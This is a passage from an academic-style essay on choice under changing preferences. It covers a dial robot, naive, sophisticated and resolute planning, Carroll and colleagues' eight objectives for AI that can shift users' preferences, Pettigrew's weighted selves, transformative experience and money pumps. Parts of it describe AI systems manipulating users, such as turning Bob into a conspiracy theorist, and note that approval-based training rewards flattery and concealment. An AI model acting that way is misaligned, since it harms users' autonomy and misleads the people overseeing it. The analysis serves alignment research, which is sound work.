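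This problem does not arise when the agent has finitely many options. The robot has three drinks-or-dial actions and a bolt, so backward induction always finds a plan for it. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also assumes finitely many actions, so it does not conflict with Peleg and Yaari's example.

### Paying for fewer options

The sophisticated robot gives up a day of tea to make sure it won't be able to want coffee. An agent with stable preferences and full information would never give anything up to lose an option, because it could leave the option unused. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, an agent that prefers to lose an option reveals that it expects to take that option if it stays available. Such evidence is useful because, as *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out, an observer who sees only choices never sees the plan that the person abandoned.

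The agent's expectation could still be wrong, so its willingness to pay does not prove it is sophisticated. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore also look at what the agent does later. A sophisticated planner doesn't mind losing an option it would not take, but a naive planner may, because it may have been counting on that option. Suppose there is no bolt, and on day one somebody offers to take away all the tea on the evening of day two. The naive robot objects because it expects to make tea all week, while the sophisticated robot is indifferent because it knows it will be making coffee.

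Gul and Pesendorfer prefer another explanation for why an agent would pay to lose an option. A saver who puts her money in an account that she can't touch may have had the same preferences all along. She most prefers to spend little with no temptation nearby, then to give in to a temptation, and least of all to resist one, because resisting is unpleasant. This explanation keeps her preferences fixed by treating the available options as part of the outcome, much as a defender of fixed preferences did with the dial. It is plausible for a person who finds self-control tiring, but applying it to the robot would mean inventing a temptation that isn't in its table of values.

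It is also unclear how much of people's planning is sophisticated. Tyson describes David Laibson's argument that large holdings in houses and pensions are evidence that people like to restrict their future choices. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house, and that employers and governments may have designed pension schemes to steer people who do not foresee their own behaviour. He expects a good account of human choice to combine naive and sophisticated planning.

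### Consistency or resolve?

Hammond argued that rational behaviour has to be consistent, and the abstracts in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* outline his case. In 1976 he showed that, under certain assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices both fail to match any preference ordering unless they coincide, which happens only when the agent's tastes do not really conflict over time. In 1988 he started from two requirements. The agent should make any later decision as it would if the problem had started there, and its choices should depend on the outcomes it can reach, not on how the decisions leading to them are arranged.

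Hammond showed that these requirements imply a preference ordering that satisfies the independence axiom, the core of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it if both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third prize. If the agent's preferences are also continuous, it must maximise expected utility.

Lotito discusses an example that illustrates the point without any change of tastes. Let A be a sure $1 million and B a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and suppose a person has an 11% chance of getting whichever she chooses. Many people prefer A if they get $1 million in the other 89% of cases, but prefer B if they get nothing in those cases. Now suppose someone with these preferences chooses between A and B only after chance has ruled out the 89%. She then faces the same choice whether the 89% would have given her $1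 million or nothing. Taking A breaks the plan she would have made in the second case, and taking B breaks the one she would have made in the first.

The drug example violates Hammond's second requirement. If the person could choose her whole future at once, she would take the drug and then stop. When she has to decide in two stages, she never starts if she is sophisticated and becomes an addict if she is naive. Hammond's argument implies that her preferences, taken together, are flawed, but she can't correct this flaw by reasoning, because the drug will change what she wants. Both choices open to her count as incoherent, although one is clearly better for her.

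*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) raises a different objection, to the step to expected utility. A person's attitude to risk may be one of her ends and not merely a way of valuing outcomes. If so, choices that violate the independence axiom need not leave her worse off by her own standards.

McClennen rejects the requirement to choose as if the problem had just started. In his view, an agent's earlier plan can give it a reason to act. The main attraction is that a resolute agent can keep to its plan without using resources to bind itself. The resolute robot gets 5 by setting T, while the sophisticated robot gets 4 because it has to spend a day on the bolt. The resolute drug user gets her favourite outcome, which no sophisticated planner can reach without some outside means of stopping.

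One objection is that the agent will have no reason to keep to the plan later. On day three, with its dial at C, the robot can have three days of coffee, worth 6 to it, or three days of tea, worth nothing. It made the plan when its dial was at a different setting, and it can no longer affect what happened on days one and two.

This objection is stronger when less of the agent's outlook survives the change. The *Dynamic Choice* entry focuses on people with a large, lasting concern that their separate choices serve badly, such as the retirement saver. She wants a decent pension both before and after each temptation, so she still has a reason to keep to the plan while she is tempted. The robot keeps no such concern when its dial moves. McClennen's proposal is convincing for the saver, but it would require the robot to act on preferences it no longer has.

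### Binding a part of oneself

Strotz's paper opens with a line from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The Sirens' song changes what Odysseus wants but does not affect the ropes or the crew, who have wax in their ears. An embedded agent may have no commitment device that is similarly protected. The robot's bolt is attached to the robot, so anything that can move the dial may also be able to loosen the bolt.

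In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) make planning consistent for an agent that is part of its environment by giving it a fixed lifetime and working out the value of each action recursively. They add that the environment might still modify the agent's algorithm so that it does something it never planned, so their guarantee covers the agent's planning but not whether it carries out the plan.

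Their model also requires the agent to give every action some positive probability, because otherwise it could not work out what would follow from that action. The agent therefore has to represent a commitment as changing what an action leads to, rather than as making the action impossible. For example, the robot can still push the bolted dial, but the dial will not move.

To make tea on day three through resolve, the robot also needs some part that stores the plan made on day one and controls its arm despite the dial. So on day one the robot chooses between two arrangements of its own parts, one in which a bolt holds the dial still and one in which a stored plan overrides it. McClennen's distinction between resolving and precommitting becomes a difference in the resources each arrangement needs and how reliably it works.

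Suppose storing the plan doesn't reduce the payoff, and the plan has a probability r of still controlling the arm after the dial moves. Relying on it has an expected payoff of 5r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 3r under setting T. This is more than the 4 from a perfectly reliable bolt only if r is above two thirds. To estimate r, the robot has to predict its own behaviour under preferences it may never have had. If it is too confident, it leaves the dial unbolted, makes tea for two days and then makes coffee, just like the naive robot.

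## Which preferences should count when a choice changes them?

The robot bolts its dial on day one to stop its later self from wanting coffee. It can predict what that later self would do by working backwards from day five, but this method can't determine whether the later self's wishes should count. People face the same question when they consider having a child, emigrating or taking a drug that will change what they care about.

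### Reward functions that can change

Carroll and colleagues study the question with a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible preference states
- A, the available actions
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next preference state, given the current ones and the action
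- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each preference state θ, which gives a number to every step from a state s to a state s′ by an action a

Each preference state assigns a score to everything that happens, including what happens while the agent is in a different state. For the robot, setting C assigns a score of 2 to a day of coffee even if the dial is at T, and setting T assigns the same day a score of 0.

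A policy is optimal with respect to a preference state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when scored by θ. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every preference state that could arise. The robot's week is ambiguous because the best plan under setting T is five days of tea, worth 5, while the best plan under setting C is five days of coffee, worth 10. If one plan were best under both settings, the robot could follow it.

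In the model, an AI system chooses the actions and a person evaluates them, and the actions can change that person's preferences. The robot, like someone deciding whether to have a child, both chooses its actions and evaluates them. The definition of normative ambiguity doesn't mention who acts, so it applies unchanged to a single agent. But the AI keeps to its policy whatever happens to the person's preferences, whereas an agent that changes its own preferences will make its next decision with the new ones, and may need to commit itself in advance if it wants its plan carried out. Some of the intuitions are also weaker for a single agent, because it seems wrong for a machine to manipulate someone but less obviously wrong for people to set out to change themselves.

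### The conspiracy theorist and the reluctant poet

The main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the "influenced" state, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob values being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100. The influenced Bob values being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. The totals over three steps are as follows.

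| Who evaluates the three steps | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob each time |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| The influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

In the last row, the first influencing action scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when the AI takes it. Every later one scores 100. After two steps the total is 0, less than the 20 from leaving him alone, but from the third step onwards influencing him gives the higher total.

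One could argue that the original Bob's −100 is too small, because he would object more strongly if he understood that he would spend years as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers to match, and the two could keep exaggerating forever to get their way. The reply is fair, but it also shows how much the example depends on the size of numbers that nobody has justified.

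A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a reason not to rely on a person's initial preferences, even though Bob's case seems to support doing so. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could get him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would score each further step as one at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it. This would be true however miserable he became, because his initial preferences give his later feelings no weight.

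### Eight objectives

To get an answer in ambiguous cases, a theorist has to choose a rule for scoring the whole course of events. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules.

| Objective | Which preferences score each step | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Influences him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
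| Real-time | Those in force at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-drift | Those he would have had if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | Those in force at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those in force now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
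| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimous | Every set, each of which must find the policy no worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. In a milder example, set in a simulated kitchen, a person who cares only about delivering plates of soup would come to like handling onions by doing it, so a robot that serves the person's initial preferences gets in the way whenever they reach for an onion. Serving initial preferences can also lead an AI to change them. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him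 to two only by making him anxious enough to aim for three. The result scores a perfect 0 under his original preferences and −5 under his new ones.

The final objective gives an AI an incentive to shape the person who will look back, although the usual argument for it is that people judge better with hindsight. In Bob's case, a single influencing action is enough, because the influenced Bob scores it at 100, while the original Bob would have scored inaction at only 10. In Derek's case, the assistant lets him stop being a poet at the last step, so that he is ambitious when he looks back. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery and concealment.

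The real-time objective, which Carroll and colleagues compare to that of recommender systems trained to maximise clicks, scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. It fails in Bob's case even though he would recover if the AI left him alone. They also proved a general result for permanent changes. Suppose there are two sets of preferences, the change from the first to the second cannot be undone, and chance plays no part. If life after the change can score more per step, by the new preferences, than the best life without it scores by the old ones, then over a long enough period the real-time objective always favours the change. This holds however much the person hates the change at the time, because the gain recurs at every step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss.

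Natural-drift scoring allows for people growing up, because it uses the preferences they would have developed anyway. It still leads to Derek becoming a poet, since he would have remained ambitious if left alone. The constrained objective rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a teacher or a therapist, and in most of the examples it permits only inaction.

A myopic AI can't plan to benefit from changing someone, but it may do so by accident. Clickbait scores well with a reader at first but later leaves them disillusioned, so an AI that plans only one step ahead always serves it. An AI that plans further ahead takes the disillusionment into account, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The length of the horizon therefore gives no general protection, since a short one is safe for Bob but the clickbait reader needs a longer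 one.

The privileged objective works well if somebody has picked the right preferences. Picking the ambitious Derek's preferences leads to the poems again. Some philosophers would pick the preferences a person would have if fully informed, calm and impartial, but no real person is ever in that state, so we can't ask anyone what those preferences are.

The unanimous objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is their own proposal. A policy π passes if

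EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ,

where EU is the expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that no other passing policy beats by some θ without losing by another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But each preference state that could come about has a veto, however strange it is, and often only inaction survives. A single agent also has no obvious equivalent of inaction. An AI's policy can be compared with a world in which nobody built the AI, but the robot has to spend its days somehow. If inaction means making tea all week, then unanimity keeps the robot making tea, because every other plan scores less by setting T. If it means making coffee all week, the same rule keeps it making coffee.

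A ninth formula is unlikely to do better, because Bob's problem has the same formal structure as that of Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. A rule based only on structure therefore can't support both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to stay on the couch can keep a single rule, but must then accept it in every other case with that structure.

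### A committee of selves

None of the eight objectives weighs a person's past, present and future preferences against one another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed a theory that does, after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats himself as a collective of selves with different values and chooses on its behalf, valuing each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities the selves give it.

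Pettigrew argues that a past self's preferences may deserve some weight because the present self benefits from its sacrifices. He also argues that a future self's preferences deserve more weight the more memories and beliefs it shares with the present self, and the closer its values are to the present self's. A student who despises money therefore need not give much weight to the preferences of the banker she could become.

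Suppose the robot scores each plan by the preferences of the selves it would contain. In a week of tea, every self is at setting T, so the plan scores 5. If the robot turns the dial on day one and then makes coffee, the day-one self scores the week at 0 and the four later selves each score it at 8. If w is the combined weight of the later selves, this plan scores 8w, which is more than 5 when w is above 5/8. With equal weights for all five days, w is 4/5 and the plan scores 6.4, so the robot turns the dial.

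The robot at C remembers everything the robot at T did, which suggests a high w, but shares none of its values, which suggests a low one. Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few strict limits on the weights, and he relies on a looser idea of what is reasonable, which includes moral considerations. This may be realistic, but it means that two robots with the same table and theory could reasonably make opposite choices.

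### How many days of tea is a day of coffee worth?

The most serious objection to Pettigrew's theory is that it averages numbers that may have no common scale. The dial robot's choice depends on such a scale. If the robot turns the dial on day one, it gets four days of coffee instead of five days of tea. Scored in real time, turning is better only if a day of coffee at C is worth more than 1.25 days of tea at T. In the table, a day of coffee is worth 2 and a day of tea is worth 1, so turning the dial scores 8 and leaving it scores 5.

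But the value of 2 for coffee at C is arbitrary. At that setting the robot prefers coffee to tea and doesn't care whether it makes tea or turns the dial. It would have the same preferences, even over gambles, if the table gave coffee a value of 1.2 or 200. With 1.2, four days of coffee are worth 4.8 and the robot should stay at T. The zero point is also arbitrary. Adding 3 to every entry in the C column doesn't change what the robot would choose at C, but it makes four days of tea at that setting worth 12, so the robot should turn the dial to C even if it would go on making tea.

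Decision theorists usually treat the unit and zero point of a utility scale as arbitrary, because neither affects what an agent with one set of preferences will choose. Comparing two sets of preferences requires more information, which Pettigrew's weights don't supply. Halving the numbers in the C column would make the plan of turning the dial worth 4w, which is below 5 for any weight.

Carroll and colleagues show that the real-time objective can reject a policy even when every preference state ranks it highest. Suppose the dial's other setting also favoured tea, but gave it 3 a day instead of 1. Both settings would then rank five days of tea first. But the real-time objective would give 12 to turning the dial and then making tea for four days, and 5 to making tea for five days at T. The robot would therefore give up a day of tea to reach the setting that scores tea higher, even though both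 settings rank that policy lower.

Four of the eight objectives avoid comparing preference states. The initial and privileged objectives use a single reward function throughout, the myopic one uses only today's, and the unanimous one compares each function only with itself. The other four can require a comparison. The final objective is one of these because different actions may lead to different final preferences, and the AI then has to compare the influenced Bob's 100 with the original Bob's 10.

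One could fix the rate by convention, for instance by giving the best day at each setting the value 1 and the worst the value 0. A day of coffee would then be worth as much as a day of tea, and the robot would stay at T. But this assumes that the robot cares equally about its drinks at every setting, which is part of what was in dispute. The robot can't settle the matter by consulting its own preferences either, because at T it gives no value to a day of coffee, and at C it gives none to a day of tea.

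The problem may be less hopeless for people. Someone who has been both lonely and in love can give some idea of how much more things mattered to her in one state than in the other. But she is judging as the person she is now, and relying on her memory of how she used to feel.

### When the agent cannot know what it will value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often lack a table like the robot's when they make their most important choices. She calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if only people who have had it know what it is like, and "personally transformative" if it changes a person's core preferences. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

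To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a person needs a value for each way it might turn out. In Paul's view, much of that value lies in what it is like to live through the outcome. People normally estimate this by imagining themselves in the situation, but nobody can imagine something so unlike anything they have experienced. The prospective parent therefore can't assign the values that the standard theory needs to reach a decision. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become, and calls the value of this discovery "revelatory value".

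The main objection is that a person can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that other people's testimony and similar experiences are evidence enough. Pettigrew builds the evidence into the calculation. If 40% of parents who resemble her put the utility of having a child at 2 and 60% put it at 4, she can use the expected value, 3.2. (This needs a common scale as well, this time between different parents, as the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has pointed out.)

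Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) argue that she may not need an estimate. Suppose she gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what being a parent is like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so its weight is split equally. The case for a child is at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and the case against is at most 0.425, however the experience turns out. When they surveyed people about choices of this kind, few gave the unknown experience enough weight to prevent a decision. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give it little weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

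Paul's other reply is that a choice based on statistics is not authentic, because the person making it hasn't imagined living the life she is choosing. Her own proposal is open to the same complaint, since wanting to discover what something is like doesn't involve imagining it either. Some evidence also goes against her premise about prediction. Mathony and Messerli reviewed earlier studies and found that people mispredict how happy an event will make them about as often when it is transformative as when it is not. Happiness is only part of what Paul means by the value of an experience, but by her argument people should be especially bad at predicting it when an event is transformative.

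Better prediction would solve only part of the problem. The dial robot knows exactly what each setting is like and what it would do there, but it still can't determine whether it should turn the dial. Carroll and colleagues likewise assume that the AI knows every preference state and how each one comes about, but their cases remain ambiguous.

### Asking afterwards

A person who has been through a change may not be the best judge of it. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forcing them, often appeal to the judgment of the people nudged. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the concern in 2019 that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values have changed. Pettigrew discusses this concern and looks for a different test, based on his weighted average of selves.

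Later approval has nevertheless returned in a more careful form. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their limits is "reflective endorsement":

D(τ; θ_end) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, including how the person's preferences changed, and θ_end is the person's preference state at the end. D measures how strongly the person would then prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This condition uses the same preferences as the final objective, but as a filter, so the AI gains nothing by winning more approval than it needs and has less reason to manufacture approval.

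A change can pass the filter by creating the approval it needs. If the robot makes tea all week, the dial ends at T, and under T the robot endorses the week. If it turns the dial and makes coffee, the dial ends at C, and under C the robot endorses everything except perhaps the day lost to turning. With a small allowance for that day, both weeks pass. Bob's change would pass too, since he ends up glad of the conspiracy theories.

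Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, one of which is that the AI must not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. This distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, at least if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer's nudges are honest. Both conditions add information that the original problem left out. The limit doesn't help with Derek or the robot, because neither is mistaken about anything.

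Another limit restricts how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. It caps the distance at any single step and sets a budget for the sum of the distances over all steps. Suppose the distance between T and C is 1. If the robot turns its dial on day one, the dial differs from the baseline on the four days that follow, for a total of 4. If it waits until day two, the total is 3. The total therefore depends on how long a change lasts as well as its size, and over a long enough life any fixed budget would forbid every lasting change. A teacher who gave a child a love of music would eventually exceed it. Kanwal and Tran can avoid this by choosing a baseline that already includes a good teacher, and they suggest a human tutor as the standard in education. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences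 come from addiction. But the choice of baseline then determines which changes are acceptable, and someone has to make that choice on other grounds. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the problem stays underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

*Yes, we can! But should we?* (Fekete, 2026) raises the same difficulty about technology that could reshape experience by controlling brain activity. A person who wants relief from anxiety might afterwards stop valuing the caution it gave her. Giving the earlier self an absolute veto would prevent people from ever having the transformations they deliberately seek, but letting the later self decide would make almost any intervention look like a success. Someone might come out of treatment perfectly content but indifferent to everything she once loved. Fekete calls that contentment "part of the outcome to be judged, not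 an independent audit of it".

This objection shows that endorsement isn't proof, but endorsement can still be evidence when the change doesn't guarantee it. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regret becoming parents. Having a child evidently doesn't make everyone glad of it, so the approval of the rest is some evidence. Turning the dial to C always produces a robot that likes coffee, so the robot's approval is no evidence. To judge how much weight someone's approval deserves, one would need to know how often people regret the same change, and whether those who approve have lost the ability to see what they gave up.

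Another approach is to look at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgments shifted over time to work out which shifts an AI should follow. A later judgment has a good claim to count if the person reached it by thinking over all the information, and a weaker one if they had stopped paying attention to some of it. This test does not depend on whether anyone approves afterwards, but it requires knowing what caused the shift, which is hard to establish from answers alone. It also favours one set of preferences only if deliberation produced that set and not the other. It therefore favours neither C nor T, because the robot reached neither by reasoning.

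Fekete would keep both the earlier and the later evaluations open to reconsideration as a treatment proceeds, and would never continue it against the person's refusal. This gives people a chance to reconsider, since they can have conflicting preferences at the same time. The robot has only the preferences of its current setting. Whether its dial was at T or C, it would refuse to have it turned to the other setting, so a right of refusal would leave the dial where it was.

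## Can an agent whose preferences depend on its history be exploited?

Someone else may be able to profit when the robot's dial moves. Suppose the dial now moves every night, and the robot holds a voucher for a cup of tea on day five and some coins, which it values slightly at either setting. On day one, with the dial at T, it keeps its voucher. On day two, with the dial at C, it pays a trader one coin to swap the tea voucher for a coffee voucher. On day three, back at T, it pays another coin to swap back. After repeating both swaps on days four and five, it has paid four coins and holds the tea voucher it started with.

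This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together leave it with a sure loss. Philosophers usually use the argument against cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean charges for each swap, and the professor soon has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The robot's preferences contain no such cycle at any one time. It prefers tea at T and coffee at C.

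### What the pump needs

The pump works only if the robot doesn't look ahead. On day four, a robot that uses sophisticated planning would predict that it will want tea again on day five and will pay to get it. Buying the coffee voucher would therefore cost it two coins and still leave it with tea, so it would refuse. Philosophers usually require a money pump to work even on an agent that knows every coming offer, so the pump against the robot fails their test. By contrast, *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a pump that works on an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent looks ahead.

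The argument also needs a standard by which the agent has lost something. Here there is one, because the robot prefers tea and four coins to tea alone under both settings. But suppose the robot gets a drink every day and pays a coin whenever it wants to change the order. It then gets the drink it prefers each day and has no clear reason to complain, much as people pay for heating in winter and cooling in summer.

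*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example in which the agent clearly loses. A person has goods to consume over three days. On day one she values them at ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where cₜ is her consumption on day t. She expects to weigh days two and three equally when day two comes, but she will then value them at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. A trader makes her two offers.

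| | Day one | Day two | Day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she has at first | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

Each trade looks at least as good as refusing when she makes it, yet she ends up with less on all three days. If she had predicted her own choice on day two, the trader could have gained nothing from her.

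Competition between traders protects her too. Rival traders would offer her (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day one, and on day two she would trade back to (3, 2, 1). *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that competitive markets rule out such pumps whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, as long as the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another's. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces that condition with a different one on the consumer's tastes. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, pumps are plausible only against people who mispredict what they will do.

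An agent that is safe from pumps can still do badly by its own preferences. Suppose the person starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) in a competitive market and predicts her own behaviour perfectly. Laibson shows that she ends up with (3, 2, 1), which is worse by her preferences on each of the three days. Nobody has taken anything from her, since the total is 6 before and after. Consuming more on day one is her best response because she knows that on day two she will trade away some of day three's goods whatever she does on day one.

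### A committee that no trader can pump

An agent can also avoid being money-pumped without looking ahead. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee whose members each have a fixed utility function, and which accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. This system neither maximises a utility function nor throws away resources, though many writers on AI have argued that any system must do one or the other.

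Suppose the committee has two members, and (1, 1) means that each has a utility of 1. The committee will move from (1, 1) to (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on which offer comes first. After that, it will never move to the other, because one member would lose utility. Nobody can money-pump the committee, because no trade it accepts lowers any member's utility, and therefore no series of such trades does.

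This committee has no utility function over the states. It refuses to move in either direction between (2, 1) and (1, 2), or between (2, 1) and (1, 3), so a utility function would have to assign all three states the same utility. But the committee prefers (1, 3) to (1, 2). Its preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

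Wentworth uses the same idea for any agent whose preferences depend on the path it has taken. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but the reverse if she came from Philadelphia. A modeller can split "New York" into two states that look the same from outside, one for each route. She can never choose between those two states, so she needs no preference between them.

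Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Nate Soares, gives a numerical example. One trader mostly wants peppers, the other mostly wants mushrooms, and the market price is three peppers for one mushroom. Somebody offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if the pepper lover owns nearly everything and refuses if the mushroom lover does, though the price is the same in both cases. Soares objects that this only shows that a market's preferences are about who holds what, not just about the totals. Even so, the market refuses some trades in both directions.

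*Why Subagents?* also argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. This result describes behaviour and doesn't show that a person or a machine has separate members inside. One reader objected that the result comes entirely from the veto, and Wentworth largely agreed.

The dial robot has one utility function for tea and another for coffee. If both functions had a veto, it would keep whichever voucher it held and pay nobody. But only one function applies at a time, so the robot isn't a committee of this kind. A reader of the essay described a similar case, a committee in which whichever member gets its way then loses power to its rival, so the committee's choices go round in a cycle. A trader therefore can't exploit an agent just because its choices depend on its history, but may be able to if new preferences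 completely replace the old ones.

### Passing up a sure gain

A committee that never loses may still miss chances to raise every member's expected payoff. Suppose the committee at (1, 1) will get one offer, which is equally likely to be (4, 0) or (0, 4). Whichever offer comes, the member who would fall to 0 vetoes it, so each member keeps 1. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Soares makes this argument with an offer that brings one trader $1,000,000 and costs the other $1, and predicts that capable members would find a way to take it.

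The two members don't need a common utility scale to reach this agreement, because each compares 2 with 1 on their own scale. Soares grants that when both would accept any of several agreements, their utility functions alone don't determine which one to choose, and that they also need some shared idea of what is fair.

The argument changed Wentworth's mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) extends the argument to members who face a series of offers, using the example of two people who share a pizza.

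| Utility of each topping | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| For John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only net effect is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. If that happens 10% of the time, each gains 0.1 on average.

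Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever the group prefers one option to another and does not rank a third option against either. Once no such set of three options is left, the group's preferences fit a single utility function. The members therefore have a reason to keep making these contracts until the group acts as one agent.

The argument makes several demands on the members.

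- They need the same beliefs about which offers will come. If John and David disagree, there may be no contract that both like, though they might bet with each other instead.
- They have to think ahead when they sign, although the model has them trade without thinking ahead. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or evolution, might do the planning for them.
- The contract has to adjust as they learn more about future offers.
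- Bargaining must not break down.
- The contract has to hold. When (4, 0) arrives, the second member would rather keep 1 than honour the agreement and get 0.

Even members who meet these demands may not form an agent that keeps to its plans. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that when people discount the future at different rates, every efficient way of combining their utility functions is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates. Suppose two members have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and they average the weights they give each date. Today they give tomorrow a weight of 0.7 and the day after a weight of 0.53, which is 0.76 times tomorrow's. If they average again tomorrow, that ratio will fall to 0.7. They can avoid the conflict by binding themselves to today's weights, so the contract has to fix the weight of each date as well as what they will accept.

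Most economists think that no single utility function describes a real market. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, if so, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. That may be true, but drawing up the contracts could easily cost more than the gains are worth. Soares also accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

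Contracting is even harder for the dial robot. John and David can each object if the other breaks the deal, but the robot's two settings are never active at the same time. An agreement made at setting T therefore binds the robot at setting C only if some other part of the robot enforces it.

### Keeping preferences incomplete

Philosophers who defend incomplete preferences reply that an agent can take sure gains without acquiring a single utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) starts by distinguishing indifference from a "preferential gap". Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, whereas with a preferential gap she would still prefer neither.

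Gaps in her preferences make another money pump possible. Suppose she has the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. She then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer either of those, and ends up a dollar worse off than when she started. Her preferences didn't require either swap, though, and she could have refused both. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This blocks the second swap, because she turned down the egg in the first.

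Thornley also proves that the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming. The rule could require this only if, at some later step, every option it allowed was worse than one it ruled out. Because the agent's preferences are transitive, every option at that step would then be worse than the one the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept that earlier option.

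Gustafsson objects that the option the agent turned down gives her no reason to do anything now. When she holds the album, the egg minus a dollar is no worse than anything she can still get. This is close to Hammond's requirement that an agent choose as if the problem had just started. The two are partly answering different questions, since Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires and Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do. A machine can follow Thornley's rule whether or not doing so is rational, but it has to remember what it turned down. An embedded agent's memory is part of the world, so somebody could alter it. If someone erased the record of the egg, the second swap would look acceptable again.

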